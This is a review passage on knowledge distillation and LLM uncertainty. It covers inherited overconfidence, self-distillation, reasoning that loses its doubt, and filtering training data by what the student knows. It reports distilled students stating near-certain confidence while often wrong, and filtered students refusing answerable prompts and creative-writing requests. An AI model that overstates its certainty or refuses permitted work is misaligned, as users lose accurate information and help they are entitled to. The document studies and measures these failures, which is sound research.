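Output distillation usually trains the student on one sampled answer per question, and the evidence on how this affects the student's uncertainty is less clear. Cui and Pei fine-tuned GPT-2 on biomedical questions, then trained ten smaller students on its answers. They generated 1,000 responses from each model, converted them to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and projected these onto a single axis. The students' responses were noticeably less spread out than the teacher's.

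Cui and Pei attribute this to the single sampled answer and support the explanation with an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \;\le\; H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \;\le\; H(p_T)$$

$H$ is entropy, and the averages run over the students that might result from different samples. The left-hand inequality always holds. For example, if half the students are certain of 1912 and the other half of 1921, each student has zero entropy, but their average distribution has positive entropy. The right-hand inequality assumes that the students taken together are no more varied than the teacher. Cui and Pei tested this assumption using the spread of embeddings and found that it held for at least 99.9% of prompts, but making it still comes close to assuming the conclusion.

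In a later experiment in the same paper, Cui and Pei trained 20 students from the same starting parameters on the same teacher answers, then sampled 20 responses from each model. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the students' responses were slightly more varied than the teacher's. Cui and Pei say their theorem doesn't apply here because the training answers were fixed. That explains why the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but not why the two experiments had different results. Part of the reason may be that one experiment measured spread along a single axis, while the other averaged it over every dimension of the embeddings.

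For honesty, whether a student's answers vary on the questions it is likely to get wrong matters more than how much they vary overall. A student could learn from its teacher which questions are hard. Cui and Pei drew ten answers to each prompt from both models and compared how much the two sets varied. The teacher's variability explained only 6% to 10% of the differences in the student's variability, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the teacher's sampling. For a student trained on the reference answers without a teacher, the teacher's variability explained 15%. Training on single answers evidently taught these students little about where their teacher was unsure, which is one reason Cui and Pei propose using several answers per question.

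The distilled students also gave more varied responses than the student trained on reference answers, with an average distance between responses of 0.67 to 0.69 instead of 0.51. That doesn't fit well with a general loss of doubt. But these distances also depend on wording, and a weak model may give varied answers because it is bad at the task. The GPT-2 experiments therefore don't establish that training on one sampled answer makes a student overconfident.

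### Less confident and better at prediction

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that logit distillation often made students less confident. They applied it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Their loss combined the true next token with the teacher's probabilities:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

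To study how students' predictions changed, the researchers trained 24 students, each with 1.7 billion parameters, using four teachers of up to 8 billion parameters and six values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on text alone.

Most of the students that predicted text better than this baseline also had higher entropy. For example, suppose the true next token is "1912". The baseline gives 0.90 to "1921" and 0.05 to "1912", while the distilled student gives them 0.50 and 0.25. The student is less certain, but its loss on the true token is lower, at $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$ compared with $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ for the baseline.

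Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 4% to 12% on the hardest tokens, where the baseline had been least certain, but by at most 1% on the easiest. Lu and Liu interpret this as probability moving from confident mistakes to better-calibrated predictions. This is reasonable, but higher entropy and lower perplexity don't show that the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

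Giving the weakest teacher a large weight in the loss made the student less confident but also worse at prediction. Even good teachers passed on some mistakes. On the 2% to 4% of tokens where the baseline had the right token among its top ten predictions and the teacher did not, the students' perplexity was 55% to 65% worse than the baseline's.

The comparison with an undistilled model doesn't show whether the students were more or less certain than their teachers. But Lu and Liu also compared the models' ten most likely next tokens, and those of the largest teacher's students overlapped slightly more with the undistilled model's than with the teacher's. A small student can evidently learn from a much larger model's probabilities without reproducing them. Unlike an imitation model, these students also learned from billions of tokens of real text.

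### Why a stated number behaves differently

Suppose the teacher ends its answer about each of the two painters with "I'm 95% sure". The student can't tell the painters apart, so it gives each of the two years a probability of 0.5. But both answers include the same statement of confidence, so the student learns to repeat it. It then picks one of the years more or less at random and adds that it is 95% sure.

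Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study how this happens in on-policy self-distillation, where one model acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it sees only the question and writes an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. As the teacher, it also sees extra information, such as a correct solution, and scores the student's attempt token by token. They prove three propositions about the difference between the student and the teacher. Let $\mu(x)$ be the model's chance of answering question $x$ correctly on its own, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ its chance when it also has information $z$.

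The proof about predictability shows that the student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, because that chance depends on $z$. Suppose $z$ is one of two equally likely hints, and the teacher succeeds 70% of the time with one and 10% of the time with the other. Without seeing the hint, the student's best estimate is 40%, which is also its own chance of success. That estimate is off by 30 points whichever hint the teacher had, and training can't remove the error.

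Another proposition shows that useful information narrows the range of answers the model might give. If $A$ is the answer, and $X$ and $Z$ are the question and the extra information, then:

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

The last term is the mutual information, or how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. It is positive whenever $Z$ helps predict the answer, so the teacher is more certain than the student on average. Zhang and colleagues argue that training with reverse KL pushes the student towards the same certainty. This is plausible, but they prove only that the teacher is more certain.

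The remaining proposition concerns selection. Developers choose information that helps, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time as the teacher, when it can see a solution, and 40% of the time as the student, when it can't. If the student learns the teacher's 95% confidence, it will overstate its own accuracy by 55 percentage points.

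The proofs about predictability and entropy also assume that the model's behaviour without a hint equals its average behaviour over all the hints it might have seen. This would be true of someone who updated their beliefs consistently, but a language model may not respond to hints that way.

### What applies to a larger teacher?

The argument about selection also applies when the teacher is a separate, larger model, because it requires only that the teacher be right more often than the student. A student that copies the teacher's stated confidence will be overconfident on average, even if the teacher is perfectly calibrated.

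The argument about predictability leads to a worse result when the teacher is larger than the student. The student still can't predict which facts the teacher has learned, so its best estimate of the teacher's confidence is the teacher's average confidence on similar questions. That average doesn't depend on how often the student is right.

The argument about entropy doesn't apply when comparing models of different sizes. Giving one model more information makes it more certain on average, but a larger model isn't necessarily more certain than a smaller one. The teacher may be less certain because it knows several good answers where the student knows only one, and He and colleagues found that their teacher models were often unsure about facts in general text.

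The setup of one method that Zhang and colleagues tested also limits the comparison. In the tool-use task, the worked example shown to the teacher ended with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher could copy the number. A separate teacher wouldn't be given that line. It might even detect that the student's answer was wrong and give a low probability to a claim of high confidence. On-policy distillation could then make the student more cautious.

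The effect would depend largely on how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 then-leading models to answer chemistry questions and state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time, and its average confidence was also 83.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 99.7%. A student of Gemini 3.1 Pro might learn to claim near certainty about everything. A student of Claude Opus 4.6 would have a better example to follow, but the confidence levels it learned from would still reflect Claude's knowledge rather than its own.

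### What happened to stated confidence

Zhang and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, which here meant choosing a software function and its inputs. They used two self-distillation methods. In SDFT the teacher sees a demonstration from the dataset, and in SDPO it sees one of the model's own successful attempts. Each table cell gives the results before distillation, after SDFT and after SDPO.

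| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chemistry | 31.0 / 49.1 / 80.6 | 0.897 / 0.972 / 0.935 | 58.7 / 48.1 / 12.9 | 0.307 / 0.387 / 0.571 |
| Qwen3, tool use | 64.7 / 67.6 / 66.2 | 0.971 / 0.996 / 0.973 | 32.4 / 32.0 / 31.1 | 0.396 / 0.085 / 0.504 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 33.8 / 45.2 / 63.0 | 0.831 / 0.882 / 0.949 | 49.3 / 43.0 / 31.9 | 0.488 / 0.397 / 0.505 |
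| Olmo, tool use | 54.4 / 67.6 / 68.0 | 0.911 / 0.981 / 0.985 | 36.7 / 30.5 / 30.5 | 0.351 / 0.503 / 0.494 |

Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but in Zhang and colleagues' own figures accuracy rose by more, so the overconfidence gap shrank every time. They nevertheless conclude that distillation made overconfidence worse. For Qwen3 on tool use, SDFT raised confidence by 2.5 points and accuracy by 2.9, so the gap barely changed. For Qwen3 on chemistry, SDPO raised confidence by less than 4 points and accuracy by almost 50. The models were severely overconfident before distillation and mostly remained so afterwards.

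The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as failures, so a model that always states the same number scores zero. SDFT lowered this score in two of the four cases, and SDPO lowered it in none. The worst result in the table is Qwen3's fall from 0.396 to 0.085 on tool use. After training, the model claimed near certainty about almost everything, so its stated confidence was of little use for finding its mistakes. This test may be small, though. The accuracies after SDFT are consistent with a set of 68 questions, and if that is the size, the rise from 64.7% to 67.6% is only two more right answers.

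A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning also gives reason to doubt that the teacher's extra information is the main cause of overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, which rewards right answers and has no teacher with extra information. Expected calibration error was lower after SDPO than after GRPO in three of the four cases, whereas we would expect it to be higher if the extra information were the main cause. Rewarding right answers without penalising unjustified confidence seems to be enough to leave a model overconfident.

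The evidence for inherited confidence is somewhat stronger when models are tested outside the field they were trained on. Models trained with SDFT on tool use and tested on chemistry, or the reverse, had a wider overconfidence gap than the original model in all four cases. The gap grew by 8 points for Olmo on chemistry, but by less than one point in the other three cases, which is too small to be strong evidence. The wider gap fits the argument that the student keeps the confident manner but gains little accuracy to justify it.

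Using a larger student didn't help. Zhang and colleagues applied SDFT to Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and mean confidence stayed near 1.0 at every size. They propose separating what the student learns about answers from what it learns about confidence.

### Reasoning that loses its doubt

Doubt can also show in a model's reasoning through words such as "wait". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a teacher with access to the solution writes far fewer such words, and that training on its reasoning can make a student much worse at mathematics.

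Researchers gave R1's 7B Qwen student 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time. They then gave it the same problems with a full solution to each, and counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The average count fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. Much of the drop came from the answers being about a seventh as long, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5. When the researchers provided only the solution's short final explanation, without the long reasoning before it, the model still used 159.8 such words on average. The short explanation gives the model the conclusion but leaves it much of the reasoning to do.

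Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help and, separately, on 800 it had written with the solution in view. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
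| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, and the model had written all of them, so neither wrong answers nor an unfamiliar author can explain the drop. The researchers think the student learned to reason as if it already had the solution. When it took a wrong approach to a new problem, it no longer stopped to reconsider.

The two sets of answers also differed in length, at about 12,000 and 2,000 tokens, so the student may simply have learned to stop too early. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more direct test of expressions of doubt. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 800 of the models' own reasoning traces, generated with these expressions suppressed. All four did worse on AIME 2024. R1's 7B student fell from 50% to 30%, and an 8B Qwen3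 base model from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to six and four problems, but the results are some evidence that expressing doubt helps a model find its mistakes.

On-policy training had a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues used SDPO with full solutions to train R1's 7B student, its score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. GRPO raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%, and increased the number of doubt words. Giving the SDPO teacher only the short explanation made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it.

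A model can express less doubt without reasoning worse. In chemistry, SDPO made answers much shorter while quickly improving the model's scores. In mathematics, GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's use of doubt words while accuracy stayed about the same, so the model had probably been using more than it needed. Kim and colleagues think that a confident routine works well when new questions closely resemble the training questions. In mathematics, a new problem often needs a different approach, and the model has to detect when its first attempt is failing.

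This result probably applies to some separate teachers. Developers sometimes give a teacher the right answer and ask it to write a worked solution, as Jiang and colleagues did for a small share of their medical questions. A strong teacher might also express little doubt because the problem is easy for it, which could lead to the skipped checks that Gao's argument implies. But a student can pick up expressions of doubt too, as R1's students did when they copied its habit of writing "wait", though it may not learn when doubt is justified.

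### When confidence carries over, and what agents add

Training most clearly passes on unjustified confidence when it gives the student the same confident signal whether or not the student knows the answer. Examples include a label with only the teacher's top choice, a stated confidence of 95%, and a worked solution by someone who has already seen the answer. The teacher's full probabilities are safer because conflicting answers to similar questions leave the student unsure. This is well supported for simple classifiers and fairly well for pretraining. For stated confidence, it rests mostly on argument, because the measurements come from models that were trained on their own outputs and were already overconfident.

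None of the experiments in this section followed a student through a whole agentic task, in which a model takes a series of actions and responds to the results. In Zhang and colleagues' tool-use test, the model chooses one action and states how likely that action is to succeed. One user asked for the history and traditions of Chinese New Year. After SDFT, the model chose to search for the holiday's identifier first, with a confidence of 0.95. The answer key required fetching the details directly, so this counted as a confident mistake. In a full run, the search might have returned the identifier and let the model finish the task. Scoring one action at a time may therefore make a model look more overconfident than it is.

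It may also hide how quickly small errors build up. After SDFT, Qwen3 stated an average confidence of 0.996 in its actions, but only 67.6% were right. If a task needed ten such actions and their outcomes were independent, the stated confidence would imply a 96% chance of getting them all right, while the real chance would be about 2%. Real agents can see an error message and try again, so their chance of success should usually be higher. Whether a distilled agent recovers depends partly on whether its confidence falls after a failed action and whether it then stops or asks for help. Zhang and colleagues leave confidence at each step of a longer task to future work.

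## Does it help to train a student only on what it already knows?

Training a student only on what it already knows usually helps with factual writing. The student makes fewer false statements, although it often says less overall. This approach, called student-relative filtering, involves choosing or relabelling training examples according to what the student already knows. For reasoning, developers sometimes do the opposite and keep the examples that the student gets wrong. The evidence for this is limited, but there are good reasons to treat facts and methods differently.

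### Four ways to treat an example

A developer first tests what the student knows, usually by having it answer each training question and comparing its replies with the training answer. In *R-Tuning* (2023), an early version, the model answered each question once. A single reply is unreliable. If a student has a 40% chance of getting a question right, one reply will wrongly suggest that it doesn't know the answer 60% of the time, but five replies will all be wrong only about 8% of the time. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) therefore samples five replies and uses the share that are right as a knowledge score.

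The developer then keeps the example, drops it, relabels it as "I don't know", or rewrites it to fit the student's knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how these choices differ. One training prompt asked what dark matter is. The human-written answer gave a definition and added that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The researchers had another model split the answer into separate claims and write five questions about each. The student, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered every question twice. It knew the definition, but all ten of its answers about the amount gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

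| Choice | Training answer | Likely lesson for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The definition and the 85% figure | State a figure even without knowing it |
| Drop | None | Nothing, although it could have practised giving the definition |
| Relabel | "I don't know" | Decline a question it can mostly answer |
| Rewrite | The definition alone | Say the part it knows and stop |

Becker and colleagues rewrote the answer, which seems the best choice here. They could instead have had the student write the whole answer, but it would probably have included the wrong figure.

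Relabelling makes more sense when the student has no useful knowledge. Another prompt contained lyrics from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, and the task was to name the song. The student answered "Beautiful Day" by U2 all ten times, so the researchers' software replaced the answer with a refusal. Kang and colleagues, and Wee and Baghdadi, relabelled unknown trivia questions in a similar way.

### Comparing the choices

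Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on 3,468 prompts, using a different version of the answers each time. They then had each student write biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Student's own | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Student's own, without claims that failed a fact-check | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
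| Original, without claims the student found improbable | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Original, without claims the student couldn't recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Training on the student's own unchecked answers didn't help, probably because they contained its mistakes. Removing claims that the student gave a low probability raised the share of claims that were supported by nine points and barely reduced their number. The recall test, which was used on the dark matter answer, raised the share by twenty points but halved the number of supported claims.

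Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the value of a true one. Based on the table, we estimate that the recall test removed about 7,000 false claims and 2,500 true ones. If a true claim is worth one point, the trade is worthwhile when we deduct more than about 0.36 points for a false claim. On a broader set of 500 subjects, many of which the student knew better, the test removed about 1,300 false claims and 1,900 true ones, so we would have to deduct more than about 1.5 points.

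Most of the refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people whose biographies the filtered student declined to write, fewer than 40% of the ordinary student's claims were true. For example, the ordinary student described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Where both students wrote a biography, the filtered student made an average of 8.0 false claims, compared with the ordinary student's 15.6, but it also made fewer true claims, 10.3 compared with 14.7.

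These comparisons mix several changes, so the researchers also ran a more controlled test. They held the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied only the proportion of known claims in the other training answers. When all the claims that required knowledge were known, the student declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When half were known, it declined 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When none were known, it declined 4, and 39.1% of its claims were supported.

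All three students saw the same 302 refusals in training, but only one learned to refuse much. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that "I don't know" labels help only if they match what the student doesn't know. It also suggests that removing half of the unfamiliar material may help very little, although the training answers in the three versions differed somewhat in length.

### Selecting 5% of a teacher's answers

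Becker and colleagues used answers written by people. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, tested filtering on output distillation. Their method, NOVA, keeps only some of a stronger model's answers. The student was Llama 3 8B. The two training sets were Alpaca, which has 52,002 examples written with an early OpenAI model, and a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4.

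NOVA scores how familiar the student is with both the instruction and the teacher's response. For the instruction, the student writes several replies, and the software takes the model's internal representation of each one as a list of $d$ numbers. If the student knows the subject, these representations should be close together. NOVA measures their spread with differential entropy, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix:

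$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl((2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\bigr)$$

A low value means that the replies are consistent. But a student can be consistently wrong, as the dark matter case shows, so NOVA also compares the replies with the teacher's response. Another model groups together replies that imply each other, then finds the group that best matches the response. The score is that group's share of all the replies:

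$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}$$

Suppose the student is asked ten times for a painter's year of birth and answers 1912 six times, 1921 three times and 1930 once. If the teacher wrote 1921, $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.3. The overall familiarity score is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$, so it is highest when the student's answers agree with each other and with the teacher's.

Selecting examples by familiarity alone produced a more truthful student that was bad at following instructions. Si and colleagues explain that the familiarity score doesn't measure other qualities of an example, such as how complex the instruction is and how fluent the teacher's response is. A student could be familiar with many simple requests and learn little from them. They therefore trained a separate model on 3,751 expert-labelled examples to predict quality, ranked every example by both quality and familiarity,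 and averaged the two ranks.

The table gives results for the GPT-4 answers. The biography score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports, and MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Training data | Biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

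With the original Alpaca answers, training on the top 5% of examples by both measures raised the biography score from 42.4 to 50.3 and the MT-Bench score from 51.9 to 60.5. Keeping more data weakened the effect on truthfulness. With GPT-4's answers, the biography score fell to 48.1 with 10% of the data kept and to 46.9 with 15%.

Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of these gains. Three other selection methods, not designed to measure what the student knows, raised the biography score to about 47 with 5% of GPT-4's answers, more than half of NOVA's improvement. Familiarity made a clearer difference on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. NOVA scored 87.7, compared with 82.6 for the full dataset and 82.0 to 84.7 for the other methods.

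Dropping unfamiliar examples also didn't teach the student to abstain when asked about people it didn't know. Every model wrote a biography for every person, and the best version still made about as many unsupported statements as supported ones. The number of facts per biography hardly changed, so NOVA improved accuracy without the loss of detail seen in Becker and colleagues' recall test.

### True text or familiar text?

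*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on Wikipedia text with training on the model's own writing. The researchers used three models of about seven billion parameters, each already tuned as an assistant, and three kinds of writing: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split the training text into claims, filtered them and had a language model rejoin the remaining claims. If no claims remained, they used a refusal instead.

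An external filter kept only the claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. An internal filter used the model's "beliefs", which the researchers estimated with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state and predicts whether a claim is true. The researchers trained it on a separate set of subjects, using labels from the external filter. A third filter kept claims at random. The researchers kept the number of claims in each training answer equal, because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. The table gives the percentage of supported claims for Mistral 7B.

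| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Own writing, random filter | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Own writing, external filter | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Own writing, internal filter | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

For all three models and all three subjects, the most truthful students were those trained on their own writing with the internal filter. Training on Wikipedia sometimes made a model less truthful than no further training. Llama 2's score on plots fell from 47.4% to 25.8%, and Gemma's fell from 28.7% to 21.4%. These drops strongly support the knowledge mismatch explanation, because every claim in the Wikipedia text was supposed to be true.

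A model's own writing is not always better training text. It beat Wikipedia in all nine comparisons with the external filter, by between 4 and 33 points, but in only six with the random filter. The best training text therefore seems to be familiar and mostly free of mistakes, which also explains why unchecked answers didn't help Becker and colleagues' student.

The internal filter's advantage over the external one is smaller, at up to 8 points, and harder to interpret. The researchers found that the claims only the internal filter accepted tended to be less detailed. A claim like "She was a European painter" is easier to get right than a date of birth, so some of the improvement may come from teaching the student to be vague. The probe's training labels also came from Wikipedia, so the "beliefs" it detects may partly reflect Wikipedia's content.

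All the trained models wrote much less than before. Mistral's average biography fell from 63.1 claims to 10.5 with the internal filter, and the share of requests it declined rose from 1% to 29%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 19 true claims and 44 false ones per biography before training, and about 8 true and 2 or 3 false afterwards.

### Training on the student's mistakes

In reasoning distillation, some developers keep only the problems that the student gets wrong, so that training focuses on its weaknesses. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compared this policy with others in a benchmark called DC-CoT. Stronger models wrote the reasoning used to train the student, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven text-based tests, including mathematics and common sense, and on WebArena, in which a model carries out tasks on websites.

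| Training examples | Text tests | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| All, with reasoning | 41.8 | 22.8 |
| Only those the student got wrong | 43.9 | 27.6 |
| Only those the teacher got right | 44.7 | 14.7 |
| Only those a model judge approved | 41.0 | 15.6 |
| All, without reasoning | 42.8 | 30.1 |

Keeping the student's mistakes improved both measures compared with using every worked solution, though checking that the teacher was right helped slightly more for text. (The paper lists 42.8 as the unfiltered text score, but its unfiltered figures are identical to those for training without reasoning.) On WebArena, training without any reasoning beat every filter. Image results also varied by student. Keeping mistakes raised a Qwen model's score on one test from 59.9 to 66.3 but lowered a DeepSeek model's from 45.5 to 43.5.

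The amount of data may explain some of these gains. In another DC-CoT experiment, the same Llama student averaged 64.5 on four of the text tests when trained on a quarter of the worked solutions, but 49.3 when trained on all of them. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so it might have helped regardless of which examples it removed. The benchmark measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the policy made students more or less honest.

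### Why facts and methods may need different filters

Most facts have to be learned one at a time, so training on a fact that the student got wrong adds one fact at best and may also teach it to guess. But when the student gets a problem wrong, it may know every step and just not put them together. Suppose it can't multiply 17 by 24. A worked solution can split the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. The student can follow each step and reuse the method. Dropping the example because the student got it wrong would remove the method it needs to learn.

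The two policies are therefore less opposed than they look. A useful reasoning example has an answer the student can't yet reach but steps it can follow. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies this idea by sampling five of the student's attempts at each problem to see how it fails, then preferring corrections whose first steps the student could plausibly reproduce. This method had the highest average accuracy of those tested on five benchmarks, with two different students. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the student also helps select from the teacher's correct solutions.

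Difficulty alone is a poor basis for choosing training examples. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) reports that harder examples are not always better, especially for more capable students, which can gain more from consolidating skills they already have. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) finds that the value of examples to which the student assigns low probability depends on both the student's size and how long it trains.

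Many real examples combine facts with reasoning. A worked medical diagnosis might contain both an inference the student could learn from and a drug interaction it has never encountered. If a developer keeps only the medical questions the student gets wrong, the training set will probably contain a larger share of unfamiliar facts, and could encourage the kind of false steps that Jiang and colleagues found. It would be safer to filter factual claims by whether the student knows them and solutions by whether it can follow them, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

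### Lost coverage and excessive abstention

Filtering can remove much of a dataset. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, a three-billion-parameter Llama model failed all five attempts at 67% of the questions in a medical training set. Training it only on questions it was likely to know lowered its accuracy on new medical questions from 20.4% to 17.2%, but slightly raised its accuracy on an easier science test. The student's gaps in knowledge may also be uneven. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that a model could learn to decline more often when asked about people from groups that its original training covered poorly.

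Relabelling keeps the questions but can make a student decline too often. The same Llama model, trained with R-Tuning's labels, marked its answer as uncertain on 75% of the medical questions it got right, 50% of the general ones and 44% of the science ones. A gentler method reduced these rates to 22%, 11% and 4%. It added the "I don't know" marker only after five failed attempts and gave familiar examples more weight in training. Users still received an answer, because the marker came after it.

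*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two reasons for excessive abstention. Similar questions can have opposite labels, so refusal spreads from questions the student can't answer to ones it can. For example, a student trained to decline a question about one minor painter may also decline a question about another painter it does know. The student's knowledge also changes during training while the labels stay the same, so the student may still be trained to decline a question it has since learned to answer. Methods that train confidence directly might avoid some of this, because they don't have to treat every fact as either known or unknown.

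Becker and colleagues' student had similar problems. It correctly declined 66% of questions about invented concepts instead of 44%, but it also declined more questions that had answers. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of the 30 were requests for creative writing.

Some of these refusals probably came from errors in the training data. The rewriting model replaced 302 answers with refusals, and in 114 of these the recall test had removed at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge. In one prompt, the user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten pizza. The prompt contained everything needed to answer, but the training answer became a refusal. Computer code was also over-represented among the refusals. A rule against refusing when no claim has been removed would fix the pizza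 case but not most of the others.

### Unreliable probes and repeated work

A probe can count a correct answer as missing knowledge because it is worded differently. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports that 40% of the science questions appeared completely unknown to the Llama model when its answers had to match the training answers exactly, but 14% did when another language model compared the meanings. That second model agreed with a human judge about 93% of the time, compared with 63% to 71% for exact matching.

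The probing questions can also cause errors. One of Becker and colleagues' training answers stated that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The student gave the right year in nine of ten replies but named the wrong city in three, so the software removed the claim. It kept a nearly identical claim because the questions about that one were easier. About a fifth of the claims it removed had no contradicting reply. Probes that read a model's internal state can also fail. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Llama 2's probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies.

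Each new student needs new probing, because it knows different things. Becker and colleagues paid $44 to use another model to process their 3,468 examples. At the same rate, processing 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used for R1's students, would cost about $10,000, and long reasoning would raise the price. However, about $30 of the $44 went toward splitting the answers into claims and writing the questions, which can be reused because they don't depend on the student. Processing the same examples for a second student would cost about $14, plus the computing needed to run it.

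Transfer between subjects could reduce the work further. After training on its own filtered plot summaries, Mistral reached 68.6% on biographies and declined 45% of the requests, compared with 76.6% and 29% after training on biographies. Dang and colleagues avoid filtering the whole dataset by adding a small number of known examples late in training.

Kaplan and colleagues tested a way to protect existing knowledge without sorting the examples first. They updated only the model's attention layers. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training and 95.8% after training only on known facts. The method therefore limits forgetting with little extra effort, but they didn't measure whether it also stops a student from guessing about things it never knew.

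## Can a student be taught how certain to be?

A student can learn to state its confidence fairly accurately if it is trained to predict how often it succeeds. In one test, this almost eliminated a 32-point overconfidence gap without reducing accuracy. Training the student to reproduce more of the teacher's uncertainty has helped less, and even a perfect copy of the teacher's certainty would be wrong for a student with less knowledge. Both approaches are kinds of uncertainty-aware distillation, which gives the student a training signal about how certain to be. Unlike filtering, it lets a developer keep examples that fall outside the student's knowledge.

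### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The simplest signal is the teacher's own probabilities. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, added them to ordinary fine-tuning, with this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $L_{\text{teacher}}$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

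The researchers fine-tuned three students of seven or eight billion parameters on general instructions, each with a larger teacher from its own model family. The students then summarised news articles from two collections. At the largest teacher weight tested, an automatic judge scored the summaries as more consistent with the articles in all six comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Scores from another detector, based on the model's attention to the article, improved in three comparisons and worsened in the other three.

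Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method significantly reduces hallucination, but their results are too mixed to support such a strong conclusion. The article also supplied the facts, so the test shows little about how a student answers from memory.

### When the teacher's probabilities are wrong

A teacher can be overconfident even in its token probabilities. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, tested a 7B Qwen teacher on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra problems. The teacher gave its chosen option an average probability of 74.5% but was right only 44.7% of the time. They suspected that the teacher's internal state contained better information than its output.

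Their method, PROBE-KD, runs each question through the teacher and records its internal state in all 28 layers, a total of 100,352 numbers. A probe, here a small neural network, learns to predict the correct option from these numbers. The student then learns from both the probe's probabilities and the correct answer $y$:

$$L = \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{probe}} \,\|\, p_S) + (1-\alpha)\,\bigl(-\log p_S(y)\bigr)$$

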